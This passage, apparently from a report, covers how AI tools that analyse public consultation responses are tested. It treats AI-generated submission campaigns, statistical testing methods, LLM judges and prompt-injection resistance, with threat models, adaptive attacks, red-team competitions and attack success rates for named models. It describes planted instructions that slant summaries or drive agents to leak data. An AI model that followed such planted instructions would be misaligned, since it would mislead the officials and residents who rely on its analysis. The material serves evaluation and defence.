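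Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming every valid respondent answered the question. The official total of "nearly 28,000 responses", which a minister gives in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, fits the count after the exclusions.

IBTimes UK attributes the responses to AI bots, but copied wording sent from a few addresses is evidence of automation, which doesn't require a language model. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that the researchers could not establish who organised it. The attack was crude, and letters with varied wording from many addresses would have been much harder to catch.

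AI wrote many of the responses to the European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops with a code that led to an AI tool. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) describes how the tool asked multiple-choice questions and offered a first-person text that users could send to the Commission. Dutch journalists ran about 65,000 of the 80,000 responses through an AI detector, which classified about 30% as AI-written. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes 35% from the same investigation.

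The detector classified 71% of the 786 Dutch responses as entirely AI-written, while NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026) reports that nine in ten appear to come from the company's tool. Both figures can be correct if some users edited their text or the detector missed some AI-written responses. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a parliamentary motion from June, states that British American Tobacco uses a similar tool.

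Sometimes it's unclear whether the people named as senders took part at all. In 2025, the air quality authority for Southern California received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas appliances, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigns. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the authority contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails.

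Five replies are far too few to estimate a rate, and CiviClick's chief executive suggested that people had forgotten and said that AI did not write these letters. The board rejected the plan, and people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending emails in their names.

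### Why removing duplicates is a contested choice

Real people send identical letters, so merging duplicates is an imperfect defence against mass submissions. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual vape users' responses to an Australian consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template. Almost all the responses to the UK's call for evidence on water came through four campaigns.

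Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 residents who want exemptions used a carers' charity's template. If the city counts the identical letters as one, the theme's share falls from 20% to 5.9% (501 of 8,501 letters). Merging duplicates would discard 1,499 letters from real residents without removing any of the 5,000 planted letters, because each of those has its own wording. With the planted letters included, the theme's share rises to 41%.

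There is still a reasonable case for merging the copies. A consultation is meant to collect reasons, and 1,500 copies of a letter contain one set of reasons. The number of copies also depends on how many people the organiser can reach, which may reflect its budget more than public opinion. However, every signatory chose to support the letter. People with little time or limited English may also have no other practical way to take part, so discarding their letters favours residents who write easily.

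The Philip Morris campaign falls between a template letter and a fraud. The company argues that users could edit their text and decide whether to send it, and that its critics want to silence citizens with inconvenient views. But Torbidoni reports that nearly all of the tool's roughly 50 ready-made answers opposed stricter rules, and Dutch lung specialists complained that it offered nothing to people who supported them. The Commission has said it will take AI campaigns into account when it weighs the responses, but not that it will exclude them. The Dutch advertising watchdog later found that the campaign fell under the country's tobacco advertising ban, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign* (2026). That ruling concerns the company's conduct, so it doesn't settle how to count the people who used the tool.

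A real person can also send mass-produced objections. Planning Magazine describes a UK service that takes a citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically submits it to every project under review. Each planning office then receives an objection from somebody who may never have looked at its project.

These cases depend mostly on whether a real person chose to send the letter, which its wording can't show. An AI detector would flag a letter from a resident who asked a chatbot to correct their English, but would miss a fake that somebody typed by hand. The evidence that a real person chose to send a letter lies outside the text, in internet addresses, submission times or a reply from the person named.

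The city could count campaign letters separately, reporting that 1,500 people sent the charity's letter and 500 others asked for exemptions in their own words. It would still have to identify the campaign letters, which is harder once a language model has reworded every copy. Campaign letters may also be harder to label, since Consult's first test on them produced much lower agreement than its main test.

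## How are these systems tested for errors and misinterpretations?

To test whether a tool misreads honest letters, a tester can compare its output with labels from people, facts that the tester put into the documents, or the tool's own output for a slightly different input.

| Test | Held constant | Varied | Scored | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled sample | The letters | Whether a person or the tool reads them | Recall, precision, kappa | Rare themes, mistakes that people make too |
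| Documents generated from a database | The facts | Wording, number and length of documents | Share of exactly correct answers | Problems the generator doesn't produce, such as bad scans |
| Planted facts | The surrounding text | Position of the fact, length of the text | Whether the tool reports the fact | Wrong counts, misread meanings |
| Paired inputs | Everything except one edit | The edit | Whether the output changes as it should | Mistakes that affect both versions equally |
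| Repeated runs | Everything | Only the model's randomness | Spread of the results | Mistakes the tool makes every time |
| LLM judge | The source and the grading instructions | The output under review | Share of statements the judge accepts | Mistakes the judge and the tool share |

### Comparison with a human-labelled sample

The CAT and Consult evaluations used human labels, which are most informative when people assign them without seeing the tool's output. The labelled sample also has to be large enough to include rare themes. If a share p of all responses mention a theme, a random sample of n responses will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this probability at or below 5%, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

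| Share of responses with the theme | People out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 14 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 2% | 200 | 149 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 1,497 |

(For the rarest theme, about 1,400 would be enough in practice, because the city draws its sample from only 10,000 letters.)

The 149 letters have a 95% chance of including at least one mention of a given theme that appears in 2% of letters. If there are ten such themes and they occur independently, the chance of including all ten is only about 60%, and raising it to 95% takes about 260 letters. Measuring recall takes many more letters. A sample of 149 contains three mentions of a 2% theme on average, and a tool that finds all three could still have a true recall as low as 37%.

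The same formula gives a limit on the error rate when a check finds no errors. If a share e of the outputs are wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on e of about 3/n. If staff check the labels of 300 letters and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 mislabelled letters in 10,000. This assumes that staff notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

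People overlook errors, especially when they grade a whole summary at once. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. One unsupported sentence should be enough to make a summary unfaithful. Five models graded every sentence separately. Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had marked as faithful were flagged by all five models. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five had flagged and found that 61 were unsupported, although some of these were stray website text. The city should therefore ask staff to judge each sentence separately.

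Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined cases in which two models agreed with each other but not with the original human label. Adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of 44 cases where the models had flagged an error that people had not, and in 27 of 40 where the models had accepted a summary that people had rejected. The adjudicators could read the models' reasons, which probably made them more likely to agree. Still, testers shouldn't assume that a tool is wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

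### Documents generated from a known database

A tester who decides on the facts before writing the documents doesn't need human labels. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes this method, called RIKER, which also produced the fabrication rates for long inputs given earlier. It has four steps:

1. Software fills a database with invented people, companies and leases, and records how they are connected.
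2. Templates turn the records into documents that vary in formality, order and standard phrases. No language model writes them, so they can't contain a model's mistakes.
3. Software generates questions and works out the answers from the database. Some concern one document ("What is the monthly rent?"), some require counting or adding across documents, and some are the trap questions described earlier.
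4. Ordinary code compares the model's answers with the correct ones.

The same people appear in leases, sales reports and staff reviews, so questions that span several documents have sensible answers. The tester can also generate new documents at any time, so a model can't do well just by having seen the test in training. When Roig generated four separate collections with the same settings, the overall accuracy of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points, while that of a much weaker model varied by 6.1 points.

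A test with many runs can still include too few different questions to give a reliable error rate. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented no answers in 88 attempts at trap questions, but these were about 11 questions asked eight times each. Repeating a question reveals little about how the model would handle a different one. If all 88 attempts were independent, the upper bound on its fabrication rate would be about 3.4%, but with 11 independent questions it would be 24%. The small number of questions probably also explains why Qwen3 Next 80B appeared to fabricate much more at 32,000 tokens (40.9%) than at 128,000 (9.6%).

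To run its own test, the city could invent 10,000 respondents, record each one's position, conditions and themes, and generate their letters. It could then check every count in the report. Roig acknowledges that the existing RIKER documents lack scanning errors, contradictions and inconsistent formatting. It would also be hard to produce convincing sarcasm with templates. A language model could write more natural letters, but if it left the condition out of the carer's letter, the answer recorded in the database would be wrong for that letter. Good results on generated letters are therefore necessary, but they don't guarantee good results on real ones.

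### Planted facts

In a simpler test, often called a needle-in-a-haystack test, testers plant one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. Roig points out that an unrelated sentence is easy to find because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. This may be one reason models with excellent scores on such tests still count badly.

The city can learn more by planting whole letters. Staff could write 100 letters asking for something no real respondent mentions, such as a covered bicycle rack, and add them to a copy of the collection, 50 as typed text and 50 as printed and scanned pages. If the tool counts all the typed requests but only 41 of the scanned ones, the city knows the tool has a problem with scans. The tool may miss more requests in real letters, because people who write test letters tend to state their request plainly.

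### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester makes one change to an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either version. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses how cheap it is, since one rule can generate any number of tests from unlabelled text. The city could use rules such as these:

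| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add a few spelling mistakes to a letter | Same labels |
| Submit a typed letter as a scan | Same labels |
| Replace "I support the closure" with "I oppose the closure" | Opposite position |
| Replace "only if carers are exempt" with "even if carers are exempt" | Condition disappears |
| Shuffle all the letters | Same themes and counts |

The table needs both kinds of rule because a tool that labels everyone a supporter would pass every test in which the position should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of CSV and Markdown files was also a paired test in which the output should stay the same.

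*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 rules from earlier research about how a model's output should respond to changes in its input. The researchers used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models broke the rule in 18% of tests, but when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real failures. The rest were false alarms where, for example, a misspelling or paraphrase had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. If those 937 were typical, the models really failed about 11% of the tests. Because the false alarms come from the tests, they would also occur with newer models. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten rules and rerunning them whenever the model or prompt changes.

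### A worked case from radiology

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) describes paired tests on summaries that explain scan results to patients. The researchers built a dictionary of 247 terms, each with replacements that would change the meaning of a report, and had a radiologist validate it. Software used the dictionary to edit 13,801 reports by swapping terms or deleting findings.

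One original report described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of inflammation. In the edited version, the thickening was severe and the radiologist could not exclude inflammation. A faithful summary of the edited report has to reflect both changes.

The researchers took 300 reports and had six models summarise the original and edited versions, using two prompts. They swapped up to one, four or 16 terms, or deleted findings at two levels, which makes 300 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 18,000 pairs. GPT-5, which had written none of the summaries, acted as the judge. These are the shares of swapped terms that the summaries failed to reflect:

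| Type of term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Both models preserved the names of diseases much better than the words that qualify them. In the city's case, a tool could reliably recognise that a letter is about exemptions but still drop the "only if", and a test that scores only topics would not detect this error.

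Deletions caused fewer problems. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected them in 87% to 90% of cases, compared with 39% to 40% for swaps. The figure for swaps is low partly because a summary had to reflect every change, and there could be up to 16. The miss rates in the table may also be too high, because software searched for the swapped terms in the judge's list of differences. A summary that turned "suspicious" into "worrying" could have counted as a miss.

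Between 28% and 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries of reports with swapped terms also contained something absent from the report. Of 100 such additions that the researchers classified, 45 were unsupported recommendations for follow-up and only two were invented diseases.

Two radiologists rated 105 of the pairs to validate the judge. Paschali and colleagues chose that number because it gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105) = 0.096). Averaged over all four measures, the judge's F1 against the radiologists was 0.55 to 0.56, and the radiologists' F1 against each other was 0.53.

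This is weaker support for the judge than it seems, because the radiologists' agreement with each other was close to chance on all but one question. The researchers calculated F1 for each possible rating and averaged the results. On a yes-or-no question, two people who answered at random but said "yes" equally often would score about 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.46 on invented content, 0.50 on certainty and 0.54 on factual faithfulness. They agreed clearly more than chance only on whether a summary reflected the edits. That question had three possible ratings, so random answers would score about 0.33, and both the radiologists and the judge scored around 0.6. The study is therefore better evidence about missed edits than about invented content.

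### Repeated runs

Each model in the radiology study summarised each text only once, at a setting that lets the wording vary between runs, so some of the missed edits may be words the model happened to leave out that time. Running the tool several times on unchanged text shows how much variation to expect. A difference is evidence that an edit had an effect only if it exceeds that variation.

Repeated runs can also find themes that the tool lists only some of the time. If it lists wheelchair access in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing it, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of five runs will include it. Staff can then decide whether it belongs on the list. Repeated runs won't reveal a theme that the tool leaves out every time.

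### How testers validate an LLM judge

Checking thousands of summary sentences against their sources takes people a long time, so testers often use an LLM judge. To validate the judge, testers have people and the judge grade the same random sample. They then compare how often the judge agrees with the people to how often the people agree with each other.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. They left ties out of the percentage, and if they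 included them in kappa, that may explain much of the remaining gap. A buyer who sees "85% agreement" therefore needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance and how ties were counted.

A judge that works well on one task may not work on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th out of 21 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The city should validate its judge on its own letters.

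#### Known biases

Some AI judges favour an answer because of its position. When Norman and colleagues repeated their test, Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A judge can therefore be consistent without being accurate. Testers can detect this bias by swapping the order of the answers, and several of the newer judges had almost none.

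The evidence on answer length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that medical answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this doesn't prove a bias towards length.

Ansari and colleagues mainly studied whether judges prefer their own work. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. Doctors have not finished reviewing the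 answers, so it isn't clear whose rankings are more accurate. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges preferring their own work. Using a judge from a different company than the tool's model is still a sensible precaution.

AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43% when it assessed suggestions for improving software. Adding one sentence that asked for more conservative judgments raised its agreement with people (kappa) from 0.40 to 0.48.

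#### Current agreement with people

These studies all report Cohen's kappa:

| Task | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot's response break a given rule? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Do two database entries describe the same thing? | 0.74–0.87 | 0.90 |
| Is a suggestion for improving software good? | 0.48–0.59 | 0.72 |

The top row comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the middle row from *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) and the bottom row from the study with the lenient judge, where the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Judges seem to agree with people most on questions that leave little room for interpretation, such as "Does this letter ask for an exemption?", rather than on more open ones like "Is this a fair summary?"

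High overall agreement between judges and people can also hide low agreement on one type of item. In the study of database entries, the judges' scores had an overall correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with people's. But when the prompt revealed the correct label, the correlation for matching pairs was only 0.23 to 0.41. A tester should therefore keep the expected answer out of the judge's prompt and report agreement separately for each type of item.

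Evaluations that use several AI judges still need people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive a legal analysis was, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Although that average is a poor standard because the annotators agreed so little, the agreement among the AI judges is no better evidence that their scores were right.

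#### Correcting a judge's score

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, the judge's score can be corrected in the same way as the count of exemption requests earlier. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

t = (a + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here t is the true share of correct sentences, a is the share the judge approves, q₁ is the share of correct sentences it approves, and q₀ is the share of incorrect ones it rejects. Suppose a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 approves 84% of 2,000 summary sentences. The corrected estimate of t is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%.

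The uncertainty depends on the number of sentences judged (n) and on the number of correct (m₁) and incorrect (m₀) sentences that people labelled to estimate q₁ and q₀:

variance of t = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

If staff label a random 200 sentences and find 180 correct and 20 incorrect, the estimate that uses the judge's grades has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The staff labels alone also give an estimate of 90%, but with a margin of only about four points, so using this judge makes the estimate less certain even though it grades ten times as many sentences. A judge that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sentences would do about as well as the staff labels alone.

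According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrections to an LLM judge's estimates become unstable when people label too few items, and biased when those items differ from the rest. For a consultation of this size, an LLM judge may be more useful for choosing which sentences staff should read than for estimating an error rate.

### A test plan for 10,000 responses

The city could combine these tests as follows:

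| Step | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Staff compare the extracted text with the original files | 300 random files and 100 extra scans |
| Splitting | Software cuts long submissions in different places, and staff compare the resulting labels | Every submission over ten pages |
| Retrieval | Staff ask each question in three wordings and check whether letters they know to be relevant come back | 20 questions |
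| Theme generation | Staff list themes without seeing the tool's list, then compare theirs with the results of five shuffled runs | 260 random letters |
| Theme mapping | Two people label letters without seeing the tool's labels, and the tool also labels edited copies | 500 random letters and 200 edited pairs |
| Aggregation | Code counts invented labels whose totals are known, including duplicates | Every type of count |
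| Writing | Staff check each sentence against the letters and counts behind it | Every sentence |
| Whole pipeline | The tool analyses a generated consultation, then a copy of the real one with planted letters | 10,000 generated and 100 planted letters |

Among the 500 letters for theme mapping, a theme that 20% of respondents raise would appear in about 100. If the tool finds 90 of them, the margin of error for its recall is about six percentage points. A theme that 2% raise would appear in only about ten letters, so staff would need to search for more, using several keywords. Letters found this way can reveal mistakes, but they are not a random sample and may be easier to label than letters that make the same point in unusual words.

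Testing the whole pipeline is necessary because small losses at each step add up. Suppose every step passes its own test, but the final count includes only 80 of the 100 planted letters. Each letter has a response number, so staff can trace the 20 missing ones through the stored output of each step and find where each one was lost.

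## How is resistance to attack measured?

The city's staff would plant those 100 letters to see whether the tool counts them, but an attacker writes a letter to make the tool fail and can keep rewriting it until it does. Any measurement of resistance therefore has to specify which attacker the tool faced.

### A threat model for the consultation

A threat model describes the attacker that a system has to withstand: what they can submit, what they know, what they want and how often they can try. The city might write this one:

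| Question | Assumption |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker submit? | Up to 20 responses under different names, typed or as PDFs, but no changes to the city's instructions or to other people's letters |
| What do they know? | The consultation questions and the name of the tool, but not what other people wrote |
| What do they want? | A report that ranks exemptions first, or one that omits the bus company's objection |
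| How often can they try? | 20 times, without seeing any output until the city publishes the report |

The limit of 20 attempts may be misleading. An attacker who can use the same tool, or the model inside it, can test thousands of drafts privately and submit only the ones that worked. Those letters might still fail on the real system, because the city's instructions and the other letters in the batch will be different.

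Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests that account for this uncertainty. The attacker wants private information from a user's conversation with the AI system but hasn't seen the conversation, so the testers measure how often a planted text works across many different conversations. Similarly, the city could put the same planted letter into many different batches.

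Changing one assumption about the attacker, such as whether they can hold a conversation with the model, can change the result a great deal. Cisco attacked 15 models both with single messages and over several turns of conversation, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 18.1% against Gemini 3 Pro, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% and 73.3% of the time. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, the success rate was lower for multi-turn attacks (30.9%) than for single messages (64.9%), so the order of the models changed too. The city's attacker gets no replies from the tool, so the single-message figures fit the city's threat model better, except when the attacker is rehearsing.

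### Attack success, performance under attack and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Performance under attack is the tool's ordinary score, such as recall, on the honest letters while the attacker's letters are in the collection. If the system includes a detector, its false-alarm rate is the share of honest letters it flags as attacks.

These invented figures show why a buyer needs all three:

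| System | Attack success rate | Recall on honest letters | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every document | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No detector | 30% | 88% | 0% |
| Detector that removes suspicious letters | 3% | 87% | 1% |

The system that refuses every document resists every attack, but it is useless. Nearly a third of attacks succeed against the system without a detector, even though it has the best recall and no false alarms. Recall can also stay high when an attack on a single letter does serious damage. For example, a planted instruction could make the tool drop the bus company's objection while it still processes the other 9,999 letters correctly.

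When attacks are rare, most of the letters a detector flags can be honest, even if its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose seven of the 10,000 letters contain a planted command, the rate that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' résumé study would suggest. A detector that catches 99% of attacks would probably flag all seven, but it would also flag about 100 honest letters, so only about one flagged letter in 15 would be an attack.

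Developers sometimes report a model's performance on ordinary tasks alongside the success rate of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) found that training Gemini to ignore planted instructions made attacks succeed less often without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks. This shows that the model didn't become safer by refusing to work, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs during an attack.

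### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a tool resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over 100 kinds of task, and the attack always works on one kind and never on the other 99. An attacker who picks one kind at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Sending an identical letter again also adds little if the tool nearly always treats it the same way. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

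The formula can be far off in practice. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, 24 would have been enough for a 99% chance of success. But about a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts, so some must have been much harder to attack than others.

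Repeated attempts also matter more at some steps than at others. An attacker needs only one success if a single planted letter can slant the summary of a whole batch, but if each letter can change only its own labels, one success in 100 attempts moves a count by one.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set uses the same attacks on every system, so it is easy to rerun and allows a fair comparison between two versions of a tool. But developers can train against similar attacks, and the set eventually becomes too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested that model before release, drops two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

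An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with such attacks. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to give help it should refuse). Attack success rates close to zero had originally been reported for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

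Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who spends considerable resources on defeating a particular defence. A resident annoyed about a street closure probably wouldn't do that, so the 90% figure is not a forecast for the city. But the study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand a determined attacker, such as a company with a lot of money at stake.

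The same gap has since appeared in a commercial product. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned a test of an automatic safety check in its coding assistant, Claude Code. None of the attacks worked in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. When a test of n scenarios finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so 72 scenarios show only that the rate is below about 4%. Even that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was different.

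OpenAI's own results suggest that a test can also be too similar to the training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. In the GPT-Red test of instructions hidden in content, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures differ, but converting the Gray Swan figures to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, still gives only a 3.5-fold improvement. GPT-6 Astra has probably learned to resist GPT-Red better than it resists people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

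The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so a low attack success rate may mean that the system is strong or that the testers were not very good. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a partial solution. They continuously run the same collection of adaptive attack methods against past, current and future versions of Gemini, which keeps the attacker's methods similar from one version to the next.

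### Public competitions

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Public competitions recruit hundreds or thousands of people to do it, which brings in more ideas than one team would have.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. A supplier could truthfully quote any of several success rates from the results. More than 62,000 attempts worked, or about 3.4%. But attacks repeatedly succeeded against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour in the competition, so by that measure the success rate was 100%. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, a single attempt was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model.

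The competition also compared attacks typed directly to the model with attacks planted in material it read. For breaches of confidentiality, direct attacks worked 7.8% of the time and planted attacks 29.8%. This difference is a reason to test planted attacks separately, since people who write to the city can only use that kind.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that covered only planted instructions. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the average participant made nearly 600 attempts, even the overall success rate of 3.2% meant about 19 successes each.

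Some strategies worked on several families of models and on 21 of the 41 behaviours. But the organisers published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models. A test set made from attacks on one model can therefore make another look safer than it is.

Gray Swan now holds such a competition regularly with the UK's AI Security Institute and several large developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which is more realistic than testing a model alone.

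### Scores of recent models

Developers take many of their published scores from attacks that participants found in Gray Swan's competitions. These are the chances of at least one success in 15 attempts, on two versions of the test:

| Model | Set of 1,130 attacks | Set of 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | not reported |
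| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The figures for the smaller set come from Anthropic's tests, as reported in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those for the larger set come from OpenAI.

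GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns, and its two scores differ by seven points. Comparing Claude Opus 5's 2.0% directly with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% would therefore overstate Claude Opus 5's lead. If the larger set raises both OpenAI models' scores by the same proportion, GPT-6 Astra would score about 6% on the smaller one. Claude Opus 5 would still be ahead, but this is a rough adjustment based on one model.

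The ranking of models can also depend on the task. In Anthropic's test of attacks through a web browser, without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attacks worked on Claude Opus 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet did worse than Opus on Gray Swan's attacks. The setting had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

Some scores measure a model alone, while others measure a product that includes safeguards. With Anthropic's safeguards, none of the browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios, which puts the success rate for similar scenarios below about 2.3%. A company that uses the model without those safeguards can't rely on this result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports prompt-injection tests in which a safety filter could pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores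 are for the two models combined. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark, which implies a success rate below 2.0% if the attacks were the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but a newer model is not necessarily more resistant. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are a different attack from planted instructions, but a buyer should still ask for new results whenever the supplier changes the model.

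*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes its test as the only known benchmark in which attacks have worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a buyer who looked at any other benchmark would have seen a perfect score. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but the claim is plausible, given what happened to other perfect scores.

### Tests of text analysis

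Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data, deleting files or making an unauthorised payment. PromptArmor's tasks are closer to analysis, and one involves studying a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, but it also tests whether attackers can steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. A pipeline that only returns labels and text can do none of these things, so attacks on it would have a 0% success rate in such a test even if a planted sentence slanted every summary it wrote.

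Getting a model to slant its output may be easier than making it carry out these attacks, even if it resists them. Google notes that extracting specific private information is harder than getting a model to misbehave generally. A model may also recognise that an instruction to send money to a stranger is harmful, whereas "emphasise the concerns about exemptions" looks like something an analyst might ask for.

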